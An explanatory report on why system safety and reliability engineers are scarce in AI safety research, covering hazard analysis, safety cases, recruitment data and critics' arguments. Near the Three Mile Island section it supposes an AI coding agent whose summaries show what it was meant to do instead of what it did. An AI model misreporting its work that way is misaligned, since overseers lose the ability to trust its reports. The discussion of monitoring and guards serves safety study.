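# The scarcity of system safety and reliability engineers in AI safety research

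## What do system safety and reliability engineers do?

System safety engineers find and remove the ways a whole system, including its people and surroundings, can cause harm. Reliability engineers predict and reduce how often equipment fails to do its job. Both work mostly on safety-critical systems, such as airliners, nuclear reactors, railway signals and radiotherapy machines, whose failure could kill people or badly damage property or the environment. ASK Magazine's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) says that rigorous methods mostly arose after the Second World War, when the US Atomic Energy Commission faced a public debate about nuclear power. The safety record since then is impressive, at least in aviation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) estimates that a person who took a commercial jet every day at the 2022 level of risk would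 fly for roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### Safety and reliability

The two disciplines share tools and sometimes staff, and outsiders often mistake them for a single discipline. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) insist that they are different. (Nancy Leveson of MIT is probably the best-known figure in system safety.) They define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. This definition does not mention harm. A component can meet its specification every time and still contribute to a disaster if the specification is wrong or if it interacts badly with another sound component.

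NASA's Mars Polar Lander is their example of a reliable system that was unsafe. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs swung out, and the movement produced spurious signals. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the onboard software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not considered how the legs' movement would affect the software.

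Dulac and colleagues use human operators to illustrate the opposite case, unreliable but safe. An operator who departs from the written procedure is unreliable by definition, yet operators have repeatedly prevented accidents by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators followed their training instructions, and an accident resulted. Machines can also be unreliable but safe. A hospital pump that switches itself off at the smallest internal fault will repeatedly leave patients in pain, but those faults will not poison anyone.

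Safety depends less on reliability when a system has a safe state to fall back on, as a pump usually does because it can stop. An airliner cannot stop at cruising height, so aviation engineers need a great deal of reliability to make it safe.

Engineers usually make a system more reliable through redundancy, adding spare units so that the system still works when one breaks. Redundancy works well against random, independent breakdowns but badly against common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several safeguards at once. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami because the mechanics had left the O-rings off all three newly installed oil plugs. Redundancy would not have saved the Mars lander either, because a second computer running the same software would have cut the engines at the same moment.

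### Hazard, risk, failure, safety requirement

"Failure" and "hazard" have narrower meanings in this field than in ordinary use. A failure is an event in which a component or system stops doing what its specification demands. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm when its surroundings are unfavourable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes this definition of a hazard from Leveson and explains that it is useful because it directs designers to states the system should never be in, which they can do something about. For example, a pump that delivers an opioid too fast is in a hazardous state, but whether the patient dies depends on their breathing, which the designer does not control. Medical device engineers use a slightly looser definition, "potential source of harm", from their risk management standard, ISO 14971.

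Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can carry similar risk. No system has zero risk. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate. That level depends on the setting, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than an airline passenger does. A risk threshold is a level of risk, written down by a regulator or company, above which a system may not operate.

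A safety requirement is a constraint on the system that rules out or limits a hazard. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that the system meets these requirements.

### Eight steps and one pump

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarizes the traditional engineering of critical systems in eight steps, using aircraft flight control as its model. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They wrote the paper for a conference held by the UK's AI Safety Institute and call themselves outsiders to AI.

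The same steps apply to machines simpler than aircraft. A patient-controlled analgesia pump feeds an opioid into a hospital patient's vein at a slow, steady rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus, when the pain gets bad. Manufacturers keep their requirements documents confidential, so researchers wrote a public example, Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020), for an imaginary pump. They warn readers not to build the pump for real patients, since no physician has reviewed it, but the document shows what a set of requirements looks like.

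Step 1 is to describe the environment. For an autopilot, that means the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how they can fail. For the pump, Kansas State University lists the patient, the clinician, the prescribing physician, the hospital pharmacy and the room, including its temperature range (10 to 50 °C) and the absence of an MRI scanner's magnetic field. The patient is part of the control loop by design. Some requirements apply to people instead of the machine. For example, a clinician must personally confirm that the drug in the vial is meant for the patient connected to the pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, defines the system just as broadly. Its guidance to manufacturers, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), includes the patient, the user and any network the pump connects to in the "infusion pump system".

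Step 2 sets out the system requirements, which state what the system should do to its environment but not how. The patient should get enough of the drug to dull the pain but not enough to cause harm. A physician might turn that into numbers by allowing 1 mg on request, at most once every six minutes, with a cap on the hourly total. If the patient presses the button four minutes after a dose, the system logs the press but gives no drug.

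Hazard analysis comes third. It is a systematic search for hazards and their causes, and engineers ideally begin it before anything is built. Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues carried one out on the Kansas State design in *Model-based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump* and named opioid over-infusion and air bubbles in the blood as the two main hazards. They traced one route to over-infusion in which no part breaks. The patient presses the button repeatedly, and the control logic calculates a higher flow rate and commands the motor to deliver it. Opioid then enters the vein faster while the patient's breathing is already deteriorating, and the heart stops.

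Engineers have several standard methods for this search. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work, they look for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts.

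Many of the hazards these engineers find are mundane. The FDA's published examples for infusion pumps include a pump hung too far above the patient, so that gravity pulls the drug through; a user muffling the loudspeaker; and pets damaging the components. The agency treats use hazards separately because they can exist even when the pump operates exactly to specification.

Step 4 is to set safety requirements. These constrain the system, set acceptable failure rates and call for defence in depth, which means using several safeguards chosen so that one failure does not defeat them all. In civil aviation, no single fault must be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Similarly, a component failure in the Kansas State University pump must not harm the patient beyond stopping the pump's function. If the flow is too high for too long, the pump sounds a high-priority alarm and reduces the flow to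 just enough to keep the vein open. The pump stops if it detects an air bubble.

The patient's infusion pump has several safeguards against an overdose. It checks the prescription against a library of drug limits, enforces a minimum interval between doses, caps the total, and compares the actual flow with the intended one. A separate monitor may measure the patient's blood oxygen and stop the infusion when breathing weakens. If the pharmacy puts the wrong concentration on the label, all the pump's checks rely on the same wrong number, so an overdose can pass every one of them. Only the oxygen monitor might catch it, because it measures the patient's condition directly. Counting the safeguards would not reveal this risk of a common-cause failure, in which one error defeats several safeguards at once.

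In step 5, requirements validation, engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard on the list. They usually have to repeat the process several times because a safeguard can bring hazards of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Once the designers add it, they must consider what happens if it fails. The FDA likewise expects pump makers to consider what happens if each safety mechanism does not act, acts unsafely, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon. Alarms are an obvious problem, since nurses come to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. The Kansas State pump lets staff silence its alarms over the hospital network, but it must switch them back on if the connection drops, presumably because staff can then no longer monitor the pump remotely.

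Engineers don't decide how the device will work until step 6, the system specification. The design that Thiagarajan and colleagues analysed has four subsystems, for operation, safety, fluid handling and power. The safety subsystem keeps the hardware and software for detecting faults separate from those that run the pump day to day. An engineer who notices something dangerous while writing the specification is supposed to report it to the systems engineers rather than quietly patch it. The systems engineers may then add a new hazard to the list and reopen the validation.

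Step 7 is verification, which means showing that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. The FDA looks for tests of the pump's accuracy at the limits of its range and under changes of temperature, pressure and fluid thickness. It also wants all the software to undergo static analysis, an automated inspection of code without running it. A manufacturer that leaves a known bug in the software has to explain why the bug cannot hurt anyone and show that it searched the rest of the code for similar bugs.

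The last step is to write an assurance case, more often called a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the pump, the top claim is that the device adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use. Narrower claims about hazards such as over-infusion and contamination support the top claim, and each has an argument that connects it to test results or analysis. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, who worked on a similar pump, stress that the safety case depends heavily on the earlier steps, because nobody can argue that a hazard is absent from a system whose requirements still allow it.

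Bloomfield and Rushby single out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case as the most important, most difficult and most failure-prone steps. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though its methods are elementary (mostly code review, static analysis and testing). They attribute all such accidents to requirements validation, and through it to earlier steps or the organisations involved. They give no tally to support this sweeping claim, but the best-known recent case is consistent with it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood or the hazards of a fault in that sensor.

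If they are right, the scarce skill in this work is imagining what the requirements leave out. Software tools help only a little with that. Bloomfield and Rushby note that modern notations allow some automated checks, but that the whole process still needs human skill and experience.

### Why the whole system

These engineers often say that safety is a system property. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a valve in an industrial plant. An engineer can test the valve to judge its reliability, but no amount of testing the valve will show whether the plant is safe. That depends on how the valve affects everything around it, and the same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another. The pump that hangs too high is another example, since someone moved it up a pole but nothing inside it changed.

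Certification follows the same logic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it does not certify software separately. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft operating in a specific context, because the hazards lie in that context. They compare software to the metal in a component, which has to be good but does not by itself make an aircraft safe. The FDA treats pumps similarly. A manufacturer may reuse the outline of an old safety case, but each newly developed device should have its own case.

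### Who does the work, and who checks it

In all three industries, the company that makes or runs the system does most of the safety engineering, and a government regulator decides whether to accept it. Companies also give the people who verify a system some independence from the people who developed it, and more critical systems require more independence.

Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers employ safety specialists alongside the designers and follow detailed industry standards, such as DO-178C for software. The regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. The FAA delegates much of the detailed review to the manufacturers' own employees, so the check is not fully independent.

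Nuclear reactor designers and plant operators analyse safety against a design basis, the worst environmental challenges that the plant must withstand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant and stations inspectors there permanently.

Thiagarajan and colleagues observe that the medical device sector, unlike aviation or nuclear power, includes many small companies without experienced safety staff. The effects were visible in infusion pumps. From 2003 on, the FDA recorded a sharp increase in recalls of the most serious class, and in some incident reports the manufacturer listed the cause as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of those incidents to problems that the manufacturer could have corrected during design.

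The FDA checks pumps both before and after sale. Before sale, a manufacturer must normally show that its pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and the FDA recommends, but does not require, a safety case to show this. The FDA may also inspect the factory before clearing a pump, and may withhold clearance over what it finds. After sale, the manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that the pump may have caused or contributed to. It must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if a fail-safe feature worked when the malfunction occurred. Reviewers then use data from the field to test the arguments in the safety case.

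### AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to prevent harm from AI, and much of it focuses on catastrophic harm from advanced systems. A large share concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers usually work on the model itself. They train models to behave as their developers intend, study the computations inside them, test them for dangerous abilities, and build tools to monitor their behaviour. In 2022, Dobbe found that the field concentrated on the internal parts of the AI, such as its objective function and data. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the methods in companies' and governments' safety frameworks were mainly red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke bad behaviour, and fine-tuning, which is further training to correct it. AI researchers also use the word "safety" more broadly than critical-systems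 engineers do. They apply it to a wide range of harms, including deliberate misuse, whereas critical-systems engineers use it only for harm that a system does to its environment and use "security" for harm that the environment does to the system.

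## How few of them work in AI safety, and why?

Nobody appears to have counted the system safety and reliability engineers in AI safety research. People who study the field have counted its organisations and staff, and some have asked researchers about their education, age and politics, but they have not reported earlier professions. The case for scarcity therefore rests on proxies and the accounts of a few engineers. This evidence points to a small number, but it is not enough to tell whether that number is ten or a hundred.

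### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's total for 2022 was 400.

These figures are rough. McAleese looked at each listed organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made an "intuitive guess". The estimates were 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and some readers thought the company numbers too low. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 version, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. But McAleese had also changed the model, which now applies each organisation's current headcount to every year since its founding, so the rise is weaker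 evidence of an undercount than it seems. McAleese did accept that the method misses company employees who work on safety only some of the time.

The count dates from 2025, and there seems to be no newer one of the same kind. McAleese found that technical staff had been growing by 21% a year. At that rate, a staff of 600 would have grown to roughly 730 a year later.

McAleese's list of organisations sorts the technical groups by what they work on, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), evaluations and the safety of large language models. It has categories for "lock-in risk research", with two people, and "brain-like AGI safety", with one, but none for system safety, hazard analysis or assurance. People with that training may still be working under another label, for example at the UK AI Security Institute, which has 50 technical staff on the list.

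The list also leaves out at least one place where such engineers work on AI, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Its business lead, Simon Burton, is also the university's Chair of Systems Safety. According to the university's *Spotlight profile* (2024), Burton studies how to build convincing safety arguments for complex autonomous systems that use AI.

Whether that omission is a mistake depends on what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and York's research clearly qualifies. But the paper also says that AI safety researchers and organisations tend to define their goal as preventing catastrophe from future systems, which would exclude much work on the safety of, say, a delivery robot. It also describes an increasingly popular view of AI safety as a branch of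 safety engineering, which would put York near the centre of the field.

McAleese's list seems to follow the catastrophe definition more than the others, so it was likely to contain few safety engineers. They are scarce in the community that grew up around catastrophic risk from advanced AI, but not necessarily in all work on making AI safe.

### Applicants and survey respondents

MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, is one of the main ways into the AI safety research community. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) covers five cohorts and 7,022 completed applications, including 2,210 for summer 2026. In the first four of these cohorts, between 20% and 28% of applicants had or were pursuing a doctorate, and about a third were at master's level. The reported share for doctorates drops to 8% in summer 2026,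 but that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, so data are probably missing.

MATS did not break the applicants down by subject or previous job, so these figures don't distinguish someone with a doctorate in nuclear engineering and ten years at a reactor company from someone who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning.

MATS tells applicants that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research, security studies or other analytical fields. In its call for the autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS (2026) particularly encourages policy professionals with backgrounds in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear policy, but doesn't mention nuclear safety. The omission is weak evidence, but it suggests whom the recruiters had in mind.

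The other main source on backgrounds is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) ran it for the technology company AE Studio and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with this community, so they would have missed most people working on AI safety who do not read the forum.

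Most of the respondents were under 30, which may be the most informative figure available. An engineer under 30 cannot have spent long certifying aircraft or investigating accidents, so even if some respondents had trained in safety engineering, few could have been senior in it.

More than 55% of the respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. Several asked for cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists in their written answers. Berg and colleagues do not mention any requests for safety engineers, but they used a language model to condense the written answers, and it could have omitted an occasional request.

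### Engineers who crossed over

In 2026 a systems safety engineer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety discuss their work, to ask why the profession was not "in the room". The engineer had written safety cases, attended police-led investigations of failure sites and worked on autonomous machines, and was worried about existential risk from AI. Neither the engineer nor their peers knew of any meaningful use of system safety methods in AI safety. The engineer had spoken to some AI organisations and found them seriously sceptical that the methods applied.

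This is one person's account, and it slightly overstates the absence, since several people with related backgrounds have moved into the field. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, is the clearest case. According to the institute, she led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. The institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* describes her as a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021. There she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. She later directed the AI assurance team at the security company Trail of Bits, where she led cybersecurity evaluations for the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

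Simon Mylius came from systems engineering, a discipline close to system safety. Systems engineers make the parts of a product work together, and safety is only one of their concerns. According to MIT FutureTech, Mylius is a chartered engineer who led systems engineering teams for over a decade. He entered AI safety through a 2025 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he applied STPA to frontier AI. He then built a tracker that classifies reported AI incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, he was also technical lead of an observatory that looks for early signs of people losing control of AI.

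A former ExxonMobil engineer joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, the engineer says the old job combined statistics, incident investigation, failure analysis and maintenance planning, and draws on that experience to compare AI with industrial risks.

Of these three, only Khlaaf was strictly a system safety engineer. There are surely others who have not written about their careers, and three people who were easy to find are not enough to estimate the total. Their careers do show that engineers with this kind of experience can enter the field. They also disagree with each other, so hiring more people from these professions would not bring in a single point of view. The MIRI author thinks human extinction from superintelligent AI is extremely likely.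 Khlaaf, in press comments that the AI Now Institute collected in September 2026, objected that scientific claims of this kind must be open to proof or disproof.

### Why there are so few

Employers have mostly not been asking for system safety and reliability engineers. In a survey of people running AI safety organisations (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*), the hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, who described other gaps, including "research taste" (a sense of which research directions are promising) and the ability to work in a large codebase. Safety engineering does not appear in either account, though it would probably have come up if organisations had been advertising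 for safety engineers and failing to find them. Critics see a shortage because they think the field needs these engineers, but the employers surveyed apparently did not see one.

Recruitment also favours people who already do machine learning. MATS advises applicants to improve their machine-learning and software engineering, attend technical boot camps and practise coding challenges. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) gives the formula behind the summer 2026 selection for empirical research, the track for people who run experiments:

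- Research skills counted for 50% of the score. MATS multiplied this part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.
- Machine-learning engineering counted for 17.5%, software engineering for 10.5% and mathematics for 7%.
- Soft skills counted for 15%.

Suppose a reactor safety engineer gets full marks for everything except machine-learning engineering, where she gets zero, and her research counts as distant. Her research score drops from 50 points to 30, and the zero in engineering removes another 17.5, leaving her with 62.5 out of 100. An applicant who earned 65% on every part, with directly relevant research, would score higher. About 2,200 people applied that summer, and roughly the top 600 on this score went on to the final stage. MATS had language models do the scoring, so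 it is hard to know how they would have classified a career in hazard analysis. The engineer might also have done better in the separate track for technical governance.

The discount for distant experience has some support. MATS checked the formula against its mentors' choices, using 480 finalists, of whom mentors ranked 65, and found that other discounts would have predicted those choices barely any better. Scores for machine-learning engineering did not help predict them at all. But the check measures agreement with mentors, so if mentors undervalue safety engineering, a formula that predicts their choices well will also give it too little weight.

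In an analysis of several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that its coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. This held in three cohorts. MATS could not observe how rejected applicants would have done, so the test may still have screened out some weak ones. Even so, MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. Experienced safety engineers who rarely write code would have been among the people most likely to fail it.

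*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant's account, reports that mentors asked about machine-learning research close to their own interests and showed little curiosity about other work, including software engineering. If mentors gave little weight to software engineering, they would probably have given even less to experience with fault trees.

Personal networks make the problem worse. The organisations that MATS interviewed have few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they want recruits who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on endorsements from colleagues they trust. Senior safety engineers are used to working independently, but the people who could vouch for them, such as a respected figure in nuclear regulation, are probably strangers to most AI safety organisations. MATS also found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than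 any other type of reference.

Pay and location are plausible obstacles, but there is little evidence for either. MATS prefers fellows to come to Berkeley, with some projects in London, and accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases. An engineer with a mortgage and a permanent job gives up much more than a student does by moving for a three-month fellowship that may not lead to a job. The large AI companies pay well, so salary probably doesn't keep engineers away from them, but it could matter more at small charities.

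The two professions also use different words for similar problems. The engineer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of a robot that follows its instructions to the letter and ends up in an unsafe state. A safety engineer would say the requirements were incomplete, while an AI researcher would call it specification gaming. This makes it harder for people to find each other's papers or recognise each other's expertise. But people can learn new words in a few months, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to keep a profession out for years.

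The two fields' doubts about each other's subject probably explain more of the shortage. Many AI safety researchers suspect that methods built for pumps and aircraft will not work on a system that its own designers do not fully understand. The engineer on the forum reported meeting this attitude, and the former ExxonMobil engineer partly shares it, writing that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. If that is right, the shortage is partly a reasonable response by employers.

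The forum engineer complained that many safety professionals refuse to see AI risk as a problem. That would rule them out of a lot of jobs. MATS wants people who are already committed to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and hiring managers told the training organisation BlueDot, for its *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, that they wanted recruits who "care deeply about AI risk". An engineer who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present dangers would not apply or would do badly at interview.

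Safety engineers who worry about AI often have different concerns from AI safety researchers. The University of York warns against letting generative AI directly control a patient's treatment or a car, because it offers almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software depends on. This concern is about a bad component in a familiar kind of system. In *AI Safety*, published in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Habli and McDermid (2024) ask whether the safety-critical community can realistically extend its work to the moral, social and economic harms of AI. At least some in the profession therefore know that its usual scope may be too narrow.

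The recruitment explanation has the best evidence, because MATS published its formula and employers described what they wanted. The mutual doubts rest on much thinner testimony, but they may explain how recruitment works, since people rarely design a hiring process around expertise they don't think they need. Nobody knows how many safety engineers apply. If hundreds apply and fail, the filters are the problem, but if almost none apply, changing the filters will achieve little. Programmes like MATS could find out by asking about previous profession on the application form.

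### Ways in

A safety engineer who wants to move into AI safety has more options than a few years ago. MATS welcomes industry professionals, including senior technical leads, and accepts technical researchers without machine-learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. Its advice page also points to career services such as Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into work on reducing AI risk. The odds are still poor, as MATS selects only about 4 to 7% of applicants.

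Governance may be easier to enter than technical research. Mylius entered through governance, on a fellowship that let him use a method from his old field instead of starting again as a junior machine-learning researcher. Several of the leaders in Barnes's survey said that, except in technical AI research, talented people or people with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be hired.

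Other routes into AI safety start in safety engineering. York's SAINTS doctoral centre trains researchers in the safety of autonomous systems that use AI, so its students learn assurance and machine learning together. Its graduates could work on frontier AI, though carmakers and hospitals will also want to hire them.

The UK AI Security Institute has created some demand by taking up safety cases. In the call for papers for its conference, it asked how AI developers could adapt best practices from other industries, a question Bloomfield and Rushby set out to answer. The call did not offer engineers jobs, but it suggests that at least one important institution wanted to hear from the profession.

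### People and ideas

AI safety researchers can learn safety engineering methods from books, so a shortage of safety engineers does not by itself show that they neglected the field. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026) is by someone who worked at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 on models of how humans might lose control of AI. That work started from a diagram in Nancy Leveson's textbook on system safety. The diagram shows how regulators, managers and operators each control the level below them. The writer does not claim any special skill in choosing which systems to analyse, which is the part that takes practice. *Safety Engineering*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, also cites Leveson's textbook and introduces students to principles of safe design from aircraft and nuclear power.

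These examples show only that some ideas from system safety reached AI safety research. Hazard analysis takes skill and experience, and a researcher who has only read about it may do it badly or not notice when a project needs it. Finding out whether the shortage of engineers also kept ideas out requires checking what the research omitted.

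## What do critics say AI safety researchers overlooked?

Most of the critics study or practise system safety. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, compiled the fullest list of omissions by matching each of seven lessons from Nancy Leveson's textbook with a problem with AI.

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A model that predicts crime can pass every test for statistical bias and still lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police already watch too closely. Those arrests then become training data for the next model.
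2. Accidents involve the whole system, so a search for one root cause explains them badly. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer. Federal investigators added that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.
3. Probabilities are not always the best way to understand risk. Dutch officials used a risk-scoring system in a childcare benefits scandal in which they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Nobody had modelled what a wrong score would do to a family.
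4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.
5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe, because most serious software accidents come from bad requirements and few from coding errors. Dobbe regards large language models as an extreme case, since developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on anything so flexible.
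6. Systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, so their operators need audits, investigations and reporting systems to notice the drift.
7. Blame is the enemy of safety, because people who fear punishment hide problems.

Dobbe concluded that the AI field had yet to learn most of these lessons, but thought it naive to expect the methods to carry over easily. The cases are illustrations, and nearly all involve narrow systems with a known task. They show that system safety explains some AI accidents well, but they provide little evidence of what AI safety researchers were doing at the time.

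### The model instead of the system

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticize AI safety researchers for mostly studying components. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells one kind of case from another.) Alignment training, benchmarks and robustness tests all measure or improve the model. Kroll and colleagues argue that good results from such work, however many, can't establish that a product built around the model is safe.

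Critics cite a model for choosing which American patients should get extra care. Its developers worried about bias, but they had it use healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and would have done so even with perfectly accurate cost figures.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the charge with a wider set of cases. CSET reviewed AI incidents and sorted the unintentional ones into failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from how an organisation integrated the system into its work. It warned that measures aimed only at models could neglect the oversight and integration problems. Bloomfield and Rushby would also include the infrastructure that delivers a model to its users. They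 point to the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world.

The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the electrical command to close, but when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. A gauge also suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and about half the core melted.

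The presidential commission that investigated the accident decided that the fundamental problems were with people rather than equipment. Operators began training on simulators that matched their own control rooms. They also got new emergency procedures for responding to readings, such as a falling water level, without first working out what had broken. Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons among them.

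An engineer who supervises an AI coding agent by reading the agent's summaries is in a similar position to those operators. Like the light, the summary may show what the machine was supposed to do rather than what it did. Testing the model more thoroughly would help, but so would an independent display of what the agent changed.

This criticism applies more to technical research than to the field as a whole. Nearly half the people in McAleese's count did policy, governance or other non-technical work, so many people were thinking about institutions. But writing a policy on AI companies is different from tracing how a particular model, its users and its surroundings could combine to hurt someone.

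Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, so the companies that build applications have to do much of the hazard analysis. They suggest that model developers ask which claims about the model would be most useful to those companies.

### Tests before hazards

Engineers traditionally identify hazards first and then choose tests that bear on them. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI developers could not do this properly because they had not defined where their models were meant to operate. The models had so many possible uses that evaluating the risks became intractable.

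Khlaaf proposed borrowing a concept from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which defines the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight and dry weather, while a language model's might be answering adult customers' billing questions in English, with no power to change their accounts. An assessor could then list what might go wrong inside that domain and choose tests for it. A question about medication would fall outside the domain, and the developer would need some way to detect that and stop the system.

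Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. Trail of Bits, Khlaaf's employer at the time, announced the work in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), which made the related complaint that AI developers were mistaking requirements engineering for safety measures. A model that does what its developers intended has met a requirement, but the requirement may be wrong, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander, whose software also did what its engineers intended.

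Bloomfield and Rushby found the same gap in the commitments that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These concentrated on catastrophes that malicious users might cause with future systems. They found no explanation of how those hazards and settings were chosen, and noted that studies of AI in healthcare, law and education had identified quite different ones. They also warned that a minor risk can become intolerable on a vast scale. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million would give it a thousand times a day if it had a billion conversations a day.

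Some critics recommend an open, systematic search for hazards across a range of representative uses. They also suggest adapting the nuclear industry's design basis, the list of worst credible events a plant must be built to withstand, but admit that a complete enough list may be hard to draw up for AI.

This criticism applies more to general benchmarks than to tests for dangerous abilities. Researchers who test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon have started from a possible harm. But starting from a few frightening scenarios is different from searching systematically for possible harms, and a reader of the Seoul commitments cannot tell which others were considered and rejected.

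### Red-teaming and fine-tuning as assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby most harshly criticize the company and national safety frameworks they examined in 2024, which relied mainly on red-teaming and fine-tuning. None mentioned deriving explicit safety requirements from hazards, or designing a system so that a strongly assured component makes up for a weak one.

Red-teaming can show that a model is unsafe, but it gives very little confidence that a model is safe, because no theory connects the inputs testers tried to the ones they didn't. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize fine-tuning as a safeguard because it adjusts the same component whose safety nobody could assure in the first place.

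They would rather add a guard, a simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly and that intervenes when the main one goes wrong. Guards are useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. A reactor's protection system, for instance, can rely on a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow and needs no detailed model of the core.

Bloomfield and Rushby found one partial exception, a proposal called "guaranteed safe" AI, which a UK government research agency was funding. Its proponents want a mathematical description of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI against that specification. They welcomed the proposal but found only three of their eight steps in it. Hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the steps most likely to fail, were missing or at best implicit.

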